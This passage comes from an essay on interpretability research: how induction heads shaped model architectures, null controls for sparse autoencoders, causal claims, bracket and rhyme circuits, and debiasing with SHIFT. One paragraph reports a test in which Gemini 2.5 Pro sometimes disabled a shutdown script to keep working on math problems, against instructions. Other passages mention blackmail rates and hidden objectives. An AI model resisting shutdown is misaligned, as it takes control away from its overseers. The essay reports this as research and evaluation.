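A useful tool came later, but the first study may have contributed little to it beyond the idea of concentrating on entities. Oscar Obeso and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on that study, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. On a large Llama model, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, which takes more computation and checks whether several answers to one question agree in meaning, scored 0.71. The probes used no SAE features, and the team could have trained them without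 knowing about the "known" and "unknown" features.

### Induction heads

The best case for exploratory work is the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described them in 2021 after reverse-engineering very small two-layer models that had no practical use. Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) then studied more than thirty models and found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text (in-context learning).

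Olsson's team tested the connection by changing the architecture to make the heads form more easily, and the improvement shifted accordingly. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the ability. The team acknowledged that its evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Later work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) suggests that other heads matter more when large models learn from worked examples in a prompt, so the heads Olsson's team studied, though real, seem to explain less than the team had suspected.

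Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, defends the field's record partly by arguing that this discovery led to better designs for language models, namely H3 and Based. Orgad and colleagues claim that it directly influenced a third design, Mamba. All three are designed to need less memory than the Transformer, the standard architecture. A Transformer's attention heads can use information from every earlier token, so it has to store information about each one. A *state-space model* instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with every token, but the summary may lose a detail that the model needs later.

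*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), the H3 paper, supports Potts. Fu, Dao and colleagues tested state-space models on two toy tasks because Olsson's team had argued that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, the model has to repeat the symbol that followed a special marker earlier. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when it sees "a" again. Existing state-space models did badly. The researchers concluded that these models could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare tokens across a text, and they designed the H3 layer to do both.

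| Model | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | not applicable |
| S4D, an older state-space model | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another older one | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Lower perplexity means a model predicts the next token better. H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer on ordinary text as well as on the toy tasks. A version of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8, so the new layer contributed little to this last improvement.

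Orgad's team is broadly right about Mamba. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) write that they built on intuition from induction heads and from selective copying, a task in which a model must copy some tokens and skip the filler between them. Earlier state-space models apply the same rule to every token, so they can't keep some tokens and discard others based on content. Mamba's rule depends on the current token. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the induction-head task on sequences of more than a million, while no other method worked beyond twice the training length. However, induction heads were one of two motivating tasks, and the specific formula came from the gates that older recurrent networks use to control their memory.

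Based has a weaker connection to Olsson's paper, and it would be too strong to say that the paper led to it. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, cite Olsson's paper for the observation that attention is good at recall and as one source of the recall task. They arrived at their design by measuring how much memory different architectures need for recall, and then combined two existing kinds of attention.

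Researchers had also studied associative recall since at least 1969, long before anyone described an induction head. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) explains that designers of new architectures adopted this toy task as a test because the work on induction heads had linked it to in-context learning. The designers might eventually have found another reason to use it, since the *Zoology* team located the weakness of state-space models and similar designs by sorting their predictions on real text, without looking inside the models. But the team already knew to look for recall when it did this.

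The same experiments show that results on the toy tasks could be misleading. Several designs, including H3, solved the tasks but predicted real text worse than attention did. On average, 82% of the difference came from tokens that completed a word pair seen earlier in the text, although these made up 6.4% of all tokens. The toy tasks required one recall per text, always at the same position and from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances.

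Mamba had a similar problem. In the tests published with Based, a Mamba model with 1.3 billion weights scored 12.9% on a task that required finding information in documents, compared with 24.4% for Based and 73.2% for a Transformer of about the same size. An exploratory finding had helped model designers choose what to work on, but they still needed comparisons on real tasks to measure their progress.

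### What citations can show

Potts and Orgad's team picked their examples, while Marius Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied influence more systematically in *From Insights to Actions*. They built a network of more than 185,000 papers, made up of every paper from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, and the papers that these cited or that cited them. They also surveyed 138 researchers and read and classified 556 papers by hand.

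Researchers outside interpretability often cited its papers, considered the work important, and used its findings and vocabulary. Many new methods drew on it, but the most influential papers outside the field usually cited interpretability findings without relying on them. Orgad and colleagues, including Mosbach, describe the influence as mainly conceptual, because most citations do not credit the work with changing training, architecture or evaluation.

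This doesn't strongly support either side. Conceptual influence can be valuable, as it was when a description of attention heads suggested to H3's designers what their model lacked, or it can amount to a polite mention in an introduction. Counting citations can't separate the two, since H3 and Based both cite Olsson's paper but only H3 depended on it. Mosbach's team read hundreds of papers partly for this reason. The team's figures also end in 2023, before most of the work on SAEs, and cover language model interpretability broadly, including studies that involve no analysis of activations.

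Even researchers who want their work to be useful often fail to say how. Orgad's team reports that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable.

### Counting the failures

Potts also lists Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus's 2013 work, which used a new way of visualising an image network to find a better design, and the discovery of "register tokens", which later improved image models built on Transformers. He thinks the list could be very long, but he counts informal analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, such as the work behind better ways of encoding each token's position in a Transformer. Someone who counts only studies of circuits and features would have a much shorter list.

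Potts himself wrote in August 2025 that he had no success story in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic that year, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or fix the problem. Anthropic published its experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests shortly after Potts wrote this.

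The main weakness of such lists is that they leave out the failures. Potts ends by naming fields that people once thought irrelevant, such as number theory before modern encryption. He could not list the fields that stayed irrelevant, because hardly anyone remembers them. Orgad's team acknowledges that its successful examples are a small fraction of the literature. The successes are also not all independent. H3, *Zoology* and Based came from overlapping groups at Stanford, and Tri Dao co-wrote both H3 and Mamba, so the influence of induction heads on architecture is closer to one success than to three.

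A fair count would start from a complete list of projects instead of a list of successes. Assessors could draw a random sample of interpretability papers from a few past years, note which had compared their results with rival methods, and follow all of them for the same length of time. For each apparent success, they would read the later paper, as with H3, and judge whether the same work would have happened anyway, without knowing whether the original paper had included baselines. They would also need to record the resources each project used, since one success from ten projects that used few resources may be a better return than two from ten that used many.

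If 2% of papers without baselines and 4% of papers with them led to something useful, a study would need about 1,100 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 significance level. Even then, the papers with baselines might have done better because their subjects were more practical, so the assessors would have to compare papers on similar topics.

Published papers also omit most explorations that led nowhere. If Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had found nothing in its early, aimless work on the Assistant character, the team would probably not have published a paper, and nobody outside the company would have known about the attempt. A laboratory could fix this with little effort by recording every exploratory project when it begins and setting a date to check its outcome.

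## What a descriptive finding has to show

It can take years to learn whether exploratory research was worthwhile, but researchers can start checking whether a finding is true as soon as someone reports it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by the Google DeepMind team, distinguishes contributions to methodology, which need comparison with baselines, from contributions to understanding, which need non-trivial predictions that come true.

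The team applies the distinction to Venhoff and Arcuschin's project, which compared a reasoning model with its base model token by token. Because the project contributed understanding, it didn't matter much whether another way of comparing the models would have worked better. Baselines still mattered for the hybrid model they built afterwards, because judging how much performance it recovered requires something to compare it with.

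The same standards apply however a project began. An exploratory project can produce a method, and a focused project, such as a search for a fault in a model, can produce understanding. Researchers who end up recommending a technique therefore can't avoid baselines by calling their work exploratory.

The DeepMind team also wants the interpretation itself to matter for safety, and it thinks the main contribution of most safety-relevant work on today's models is methodology. This condition concerns a finding's importance rather than its truth, so researchers with other goals can drop it without weakening their evidence.

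A description can be wrong even when a prediction based on it is confirmed. From the label "mentions of living rooms", someone could have correctly predicted that the SAE feature would be active on new English sentences about living rooms, but the feature missed the same phrase in French. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims to be falsifiable and reproducible as well as predictive. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to specify exactly what quantity would answer their question, and to claim no more than their evidence about that quantity supports. Before applying these standards, researchers need to know that the pattern they are describing depends on what the network learned.

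### Null controls

Many later null controls are modeled on a saliency-map experiment that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. As more layers are randomized, a classifier loses its ability to recognize objects, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel does, changed as expected. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives crisper pictures, barely changed. The methods that failed behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in any picture without using a neural network.

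Researchers have also compared SAEs trained on trained and random models. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found that automatic labels fitted the features of a trained one-layer model better than the features of a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this held for larger models. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly. It then used each label to judge whether the feature activated on marked tokens in a set of texts.

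In the smallest models, features from the random copies scored lower. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion weights the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The usual reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings.

The team's other control helps to explain why. A language model normally represents a token with the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The researchers instead gave a trained model fresh random numbers each time a token appeared, and the labels then did little better than chance. A random network still turns the same word into a consistent pattern, which seems to be enough for an SAE to find features that respond to single words.

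The mathematics is simple for a single layer. Suppose the numbers *x* that enter it are a combination of a few directions, so that *x* = *Dz*. The columns of *D* are the directions, and *z* is a list of mostly zeros that records which ones are present. Random weights *W* turn this into

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions are now the columns of *WD*, but *z* is unchanged, so an SAE can still recover it. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. The team's experiments with small artificial networks suggest that these steps also preserve the sparse structure and may add to it.

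A plausible label can mean little. In a random copy of the largest model, one feature responded to the token "Stark". Its strongest examples came from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did separate the two kinds of network. They calculated what share *p* of a feature's activation fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of these shares:

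*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there were more abstract, but stayed lower in random models. Entropy alone does not measure quality, because it was also high in the control with fresh random numbers, where the features meant nothing. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

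Heap and colleagues show that a high average label score is weak evidence that training produced the features. Their experiments covered one family of models, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Someone who reports a particular feature can check more specifically by looking for its counterpart in an untrained copy of the model. A "Stark" feature would probably have one, while a feature for flattery in any wording probably would not.

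*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the SAE instead of the network. Its baselines freeze part of the SAE, such as the dictionary of directions, at random values. On detection tasks with five features at a time, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3–8%, and they were only modestly worse at preserving the model's predictions. When the researchers let the dictionary move slightly from its random starting point, the SAE preserved predictions about as well as fully trained SAEs of a standard design, and sometimes better. Good scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary matches the network's own units.

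Different controls catch different errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes running 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights. At several layers, some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, at the customary significance threshold of 0.05. A standard correction for testing many hypotheses would remove these correlations. That correction would not remove effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, such as those of the sentiment probes. To catch these, researchers need to compare their results with those from a random network.

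According to the paper, such checks are practical even for large models. Researchers can randomly rotate the activations at one layer, or re-randomise a single block, with no more compute than running the network once. They can also reuse saved activations to estimate how much a result would vary with a different sample of texts.

### What an intervention adds

A finding that survives a null control may still describe something the network never uses. Joshi and colleagues sort claims with the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals, and evidence from one rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

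| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change would have made the model refuse | The change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

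To get evidence for the last row, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one component the second time. The result depends on what else she holds fixed, because other components may change in response.

Interventions can also mislead when two components do the same job. In a hypothetical network, either of two attention heads can supply the answer "Paris" on its own. Switching off one head makes no difference, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If she restores one head in a damaged network and the answer returns, she has shown that this head is sufficient, but she may wrongly call it the only mechanism. She needs to switch off both heads together to find out that the network depends on the pair.

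*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) adds that small choices of method can change which components look important. Two examples are how the researcher corrupts the prompt before restoring parts of the computation, and whether she measures the model's probabilities or the raw scores used to compute them. A claim about a circuit should therefore hold under more than one reasonable choice.

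Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in fifty papers to see how well the wording matched the evidence. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method justified. Typically, researchers switched off some components and then wrote of "the circuit" for a behaviour. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The team attributes the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

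Some descriptive findings don't need an intervention. "This feature is active when the reply flatters the user" is a claim about association, and researchers can test it with enough varied texts. If they write that the model *uses* the feature to flatter, they have to change the feature and see whether the flattery changes.

### Predictions that could fail

A prediction tests an explanation only if a rival explanation predicts something else. Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example from machine translation. The English phrase "the doctor" has no gender, but its Spanish translation must be masculine or feminine. Suppose a neuron makes the model use the masculine form, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both descriptions predict the same activations on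 any sentence like the training data, so successful predictions on those sentences would not show which is right. A researcher has to try a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job.

The DeepMind team used this kind of test without looking inside a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and comply, though the behavior could also look like self-preservation. If it was confused, a clearer instruction should solve the problem, whereas a model trying to preserve itself might still resist. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence over the task, it complied every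 time.

The team also warns researchers against validating findings only in their own field's terms. An SAE feature that affects the output and whose top examples suggest awareness of being tested is weak evidence. The team would be more impressed if adding a vector made from prompts about testing caused a model to blackmail people more often, because someone who doubts that SAE features mean anything can still count the blackmail attempts.

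Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods on reproducibility, falsifiability and prediction, and none passes all three. Attention maps fail every criterion. Probes and SAEs both get a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction, but probes pass on reproducibility while SAEs fail. Concept bottleneck models, which route their decisions through concepts that experts have labelled, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction.

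These grades are of limited use for judging a particular paper. One probing study may test its probe on new kinds of text while another does not, and only the first study's claims deserve much trust. Lee and colleagues developed the criteria because they want to use interpretability alongside ordinary benchmarks to evaluate models. They say that work without these properties remains merely descriptive, but even a description is poor if nobody can test or repeat it.

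### Two explanations of one mechanism

Lan and colleagues describe a dispute that shows why researchers need to check each other's explanations. Two peer-reviewed papers, by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024, gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. Both teams studied small networks trained to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings of five objects, such a network must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

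Chughtai's team concluded that the networks turn each permutation into a matrix, a table of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. Stander's team concluded that the networks sort permutations into families with a common structure and narrow down the answer by identifying which families it belongs to.

The networks had learned to combine permutations almost perfectly, and a few lines of ordinary code do it without errors. Both teams were explaining the same successful behaviour in the networks, so no comparison of scores on the task could show which explanation was right.

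In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found that each account was partly right. They proposed a fuller explanation and tested it by turning it into a mathematical proof that a network would reach a certain accuracy. An explanation that captures how a network works should make it possible to guarantee the network's accuracy with less computation than trying every possible input. This is a demanding test of a description, and it doesn't require a rival method for comparison. Their explanation gave strong guarantees for many of the networks, though not most, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

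*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general account of how such conflicts arise. It treats an explanation *e* as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what would happen if a researcher switched off a certain head. Its error *L* is the average difference between its answers and the true ones:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of the difference between *e*'s answer and the network's

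If two incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the evidence doesn't show which is right, however precise the measurements, and researchers should report both. To break the tie, they can ask more varied questions, usually by trying more precise interventions, because asking fewer questions makes ties more likely.

Lan and colleagues think the field should make such checks routine. They propose a public platform where researchers could post failed replications, partial results and criticism of published papers, much of which now gets lost in chat servers and social media. Over time, users would turn good practice into minimal guidelines, such as testing methods on random networks and reporting cases where they fail. The authors caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

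### How far the claim reaches

SAEs are a hard case for replication because, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025, SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If a second SAE lacks a feature that a team found in the first, the feature may be real but divided up differently in the second SAE, or it may be an artefact of one training run. The team can check this before publication by training several SAEs and reporting how many contain the feature.

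The training data also matter. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on the same model gave different results for refusal. A refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. The team could correctly report a refusal feature for chats, but calling it "the model's refusal feature" would be an overstatement.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to say whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, what it assumes, and which alternatives remain open. This takes a few sentences and protects exploratory work. A researcher who has seen a striking pattern but run no controls can still publish it as a hypothesis, and readers will know what remains to be done. She invites objections only if she presents the pattern as a discovery about what the network learned.

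### When every method scores zero

The tests so far check whether a description is correct, but a correct description may still leave out most of what happens in a network. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wants to understand networks completely, and in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he argues that this goal has its own measures of progress.

One of them tests explanations of features. Suppose a label says that a feature is active inside quotation marks. The researcher uses the label to predict the feature's activation on every token, then replaces the real activations in the network with these predictions. If the network performs as well as before, the label has captured everything about the feature that affects the network's performance. This test is much harder to pass than the one in Heap's experiment, which only measured how well a label could be used to distinguish tokens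 that activate the feature from tokens that don't.

For circuits, Gao suggests causal scrubbing. A hypothesis might be that a component carries only the information that a quotation is still open. If so, its activations from one text with an open quotation should be interchangeable with those from any other such text. The researcher swaps them and checks whether the network still behaves the same way. She repeats this throughout the network, including the parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, where she can swap in activations from any text.

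Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures anyone can devise. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and he thinks they should gradually move to stricter ones. He admits that they have little reason to, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may present a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. He proposes that the field value rigour more.

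A commenter on the essay doubted that complete understanding was possible. To be sure of an answer about a network, a researcher would have to rule out any hidden structure that might change the answer. Even partial assurance is difficult because networks compensate for damage and some of their attention heads push against the correct output.

Gao's measures are good for showing how much of a network's behaviour an explanation leaves out. They would be a bad entry requirement because every paper would fail, whether its findings were careful or careless. A true statement about one feature would score almost nothing as an explanation of the whole network, just as Hooke's description of cork would have as an explanation of the tree.

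### Counting brackets

Gao's team published a finding that does well on most of these tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. The team then searched for the smallest part of a model that could still do a simple task, such as closing a list with the right number of brackets. A flat list such as "[1, 2, 3" needs one bracket, and a nested list such as "[[1, 2, 3" needs two.

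The circuit the researchers found has seven nodes and four connections. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers' circuits still performed their tasks when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation, and performance was much worse when only the circuits' own parts were frozen. The researchers took these averages from ordinary code instead of from examples of the task. This is stricter, because averages from lists alone could carry the information that the current text is inside a list.

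The explanation also makes the surprising prediction that the model will classify a nested list as flat once the list is long enough. Suppose the cut-off is an average of 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so the model can distinguish them. After twenty tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, so the model should classify it as flat. If the model kept a true count of brackets, the length of the list would make no difference.

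The whole model failed on longer lists, as did the circuit, so the researchers' search for a small circuit could not have created the effect. Models of similar ability without the forced zeros made the same mistake.

A null control would be to run the same search on an untrained model, because a search through enough combinations can find a working subset even among random weights. The prediction about long lists makes this worry less serious, since a subset found by chance would be unlikely to reveal a weakness in the whole model. Outsiders can check the result because the team released its models, its circuits and code for displaying them.

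The researchers limit their claim to their own set of tasks, where they say they are "reasonably confident" about the mechanism. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail partly because these looked simple. Only some parts of their circuits had the same meaning throughout the training data. The shared mistake suggests that ordinary models also average over the text, but it doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

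### Planning a rhyme

The bracket circuit comes from a small model that researchers built to be easy to understand. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, makes a descriptive claim about a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model chooses a rhyme before it writes a line of verse or only when it reaches the end. They gave it a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and its next line ended with "rabbit".

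The researchers had expected the model to improvise. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This was evidence only of association, because the model might have represented rhyming words without using them.

When they then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". If the features had affected only the last word, the model would have kept the same beginning and put an unsuitable word at the end. The interventions also worked on most of a small sample of other poems.

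An untrained network cannot write verse, so comparing the model with an untrained copy would reveal little about its behaviour here. A more useful control is to check whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the line. The "green" result largely answers this question, because general damage would be unlikely to produce a sensible line ending in the exact word the researchers had added.

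Asking a model for a line ending in "green" is easier and probably more reliable than changing its activations. But the request gives the model the word in advance, so the model's success doesn't show whether it picks a word in advance when it isn't given one.

The claim should be limited to what the experiments support, which is that Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects possible rhymes before starting a line and that the selection shapes the line. The experiments do not show that it always does so, or that it plans arguments or long tasks in the same way. The word "planning" can easily suggest more than the evidence shows, a problem in many of the claims that Joshi's team examined. The method is also limited, because it explains a simplified replacement that only approximates the model, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

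The finding is weakest on replication, because Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku and outsiders cannot repeat the interventions on the same model. They can look for similar features in open models, which, if found, would show that the mechanism is more general than Anthropic's experiments could establish. Not finding any in a smaller model would not refute the claim about Haiku.

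## What a claim that a method is useful has to show

A description of a network can be true without being useful. Sam Marks thinks researchers should still try to use it, because solving a problem that other methods can't is good evidence that they have understood something. Their method has to beat the best alternative that doesn't use interpretability, even if they haven't thought of it.

### Illusory and unimportant insights

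Marks wants to guard against insights that are illusory or unimportant. An illusory insight reflects nothing real about how the network computes, as with the saliency maps that looked just as convincing on random networks. An unimportant insight is true but has no consequences. His invented example is the discovery that a rounding error in GPT-2 makes the numbers for the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as they should be.

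Null controls can expose illusions, but researchers have mostly developed them in response to new types of claim, so the newest claims may have no suitable control yet. A downstream task avoids this delay because people can judge, for example, whether a model has become more honest without knowing how the method works.

Performance on tasks also gives some idea of how far a field has to go. Neuroscientists have long hoped to develop a truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing they have produced works better than alcohol. He admits he knows little about neuroscience and offers this as an allegory. An outsider can't tell whether such a field needs a few more insights or a few thousand. If its methods outperform the alternatives on even a toy task, it becomes more plausible that a few will be enough.

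Marks also imagines Claude Shannon defending information theory to the head of AT&T, which owned the lab where Shannon worked. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting, or that it solves problems in information theory. Marks prefers a third answer, that it solves a problem nobody else can. In the discussion that followed, someone argued that the theory's elegance was the best sign of its wide usefulness. Someone else replied that many elegant mathematical structures have never been useful for anything.

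### Three contests

Marks adds a third kind of comparison, "in the wild", to the fair fight and the no-holds-barred comparison. The three differ in how much freedom the competing methods have and how realistic the problem is. Suppose a team is training a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. All the X-rays showing pneumonia come from one hospital and all the others from another, so the classifier learns to tell the hospitals apart.

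| Contest | What it requires | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Fair fight | Beating rivals that have the same data and access to the model | Rivals use only the existing X-rays |
| No holds barred | Beating rivals that may also change the conditions, for instance by collecting data | Rivals may obtain X-rays of healthy patients from the first hospital |
| In the wild | Solving a problem that arises in practice | A real hospital has this problem and no easier way to fix it |

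He asks researchers only for fair fights, which he thinks provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. The other two contests also depend on which problems people will face, and he thinks arguments about the future can partly answer that.

One commenter doubted that the restrictions in a fair fight would often arise, because a team prepared to put a lot of work into interpretability could put that work into creating the missing data instead. Marks's best answer is a case where more data would not help. One model might tell people what it believes, while another tells them what it thinks they believe. If the people cannot judge which answers are correct, they cannot label examples that separate the two models.

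For the same reason, Marks advises against tasks where the problem is easy to see in a model's outputs. Ordinary training is very good at correcting behaviour that people can observe and grade, so interpretability will probably do worse. He also counts a linear probe as a rival to interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from the direction it finds. He thinks some of the field's disappointing results came from choosing tasks where interpretability was unlikely to beat other methods.

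### The nurses and the professors

Marks's own example of a fair comparison shows how easily researchers can miss a strong baseline. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a paper on building circuits from SAE features. They tested it on the task of telling nurses from professors using short professional biographies. Every nurse in the training data was a woman and every professor was a man, but gender and profession were unrelated in the test data, so a classifier that had learned gender would often be wrong.

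The team trained a linear probe on the activations of a small language model, averaged over each biography, and then applied SHIFT:

1. Find the SAE features with the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Read examples of what activates each one, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features, here those related to gender.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data with those features still off.

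The original classifier was 63% accurate on the test data. SHIFT with retraining raised this to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on data without the bias, and it didn't need any biographies of male nurses or female professors. The team compared SHIFT with only one other method, a concept bottleneck model.

The test of deleting gendered words comes from Tim Hua's *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* (2025). Hua deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on the remaining text. He also repeated SHIFT with only some of its features switched off. The worst-group column gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it was least accurate.

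| Method | Accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63 | not reported |
| SHIFT, all 55 features off, no retraining | 88.5 | 76 |
| SHIFT, only the 10 word-level features off | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 features off | 84 | 58.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93 | not reported |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 4 | 86.5 | not reported |
| Deleting gendered words, probe on layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |

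The ten word-level features come from the start of the model, before any layer has combined information from different words, so they can respond only to individual tokens, such as "she". Switching off these ten worked better than switching off all the others, especially for the worst group.

Whether deletion matched SHIFT depends on the layer. SHIFT's 93% came from a probe on layer 4, where deletion reached 86.5%. But someone who wants an unbiased classifier can use layer 1, where deletion did slightly better than SHIFT had on layer 4. A fully matched comparison would require testing SHIFT on layer 1 too. In another test, Hua trained a probe on a different model's word representations before any layer had processed them. With gendered words deleted, it scored 92.7%, so the task barely required a language model.

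Hua thought the biographies were too easy to test SHIFT properly, so he did not conclude that it was a bad method. He pointed to promising results from similar methods on harder data, and suggested using SHIFT to build a better detector of deception, which can't depend on a short list of words.

Marks agreed with the criticism, and distinguished between using a downstream test to show that a method works as intended and using one to show that it beats competing methods. SHIFT could have left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn it, and the experiment showed that this did not happen. Hua's result counted against SHIFT in the comparison with competing methods.

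Marks worries that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion". He therefore finds it shaky to argue that word deletion will obviously fail on harder problems, whereas nothing suggests that SHIFT will. He thinks SHIFT's results without the word-level features are very weak evidence that it would work more generally, and that only further tests can show whether it does.

SHIFT gives a researcher a list of features in which she might notice that gender is the problem, whereas she must already know this to delete gendered words. The scores don't measure this advantage. Marks calls it a minor point, and elsewhere says he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for discovering such correlations. He cares more about removing a known correlation when no labelled examples isolate it. Deleting words doesn't require such examples either, but it only works if a few words reveal the concept.

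SHIFT is one of three cases in which Marks saw simple methods catch up with SAEs. In the others, searching the training data by meaning helped investigators find a model's hidden objective, and linear probes also exposed misleading patterns in datasets. Marks concludes from such cases that the original task was easier than it seemed, so success on it is weaker evidence for SAEs. He also concludes that tasks where interpretability has an advantage are rarer than he had thought, so the whole field matters less. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on which simple method caught up. Searching the training data involves no interpretability, so that result mostly counts against the field. A linear probe that reveals a fault in a dataset is arguably an interpretability method itself, so its success mostly shifts credit within the field.

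### Criteria for practical use

Marks treats usefulness mainly as evidence about insights. Orgad and colleagues treat it as a goal in itself, and use concreteness and validation to grade how far work has progressed towards an action. *Concreteness* is how precisely researchers specify what someone should do. "This could inform safety research" scores low, and a procedure with implementation details scores high. *Validation* is how much evidence shows that the action helps with something outside interpretability.

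A project that rates low on both scales can still lead to one that rates high. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described certain layers of a language model as a memory that matches patterns and retrieves associated information. They recommended no particular action, but others later used this description to edit facts stored in models, and Orgad's team rates that editing work highly on both scales. The team also gives a high rating to a study in which Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any human player, and taught them to people. Precise proposals that nobody has tested fall between these extremes.

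For methods that change a model's output, the team proposes four criteria. The method should outperform standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, produce results that hold in other settings and models, and leave unrelated abilities intact. The explanation should also identify the right components. For example, if researchers claim to have found the part of a model that compares two items when it sorts a list, they should be able to intervene there and make the model swap those items.

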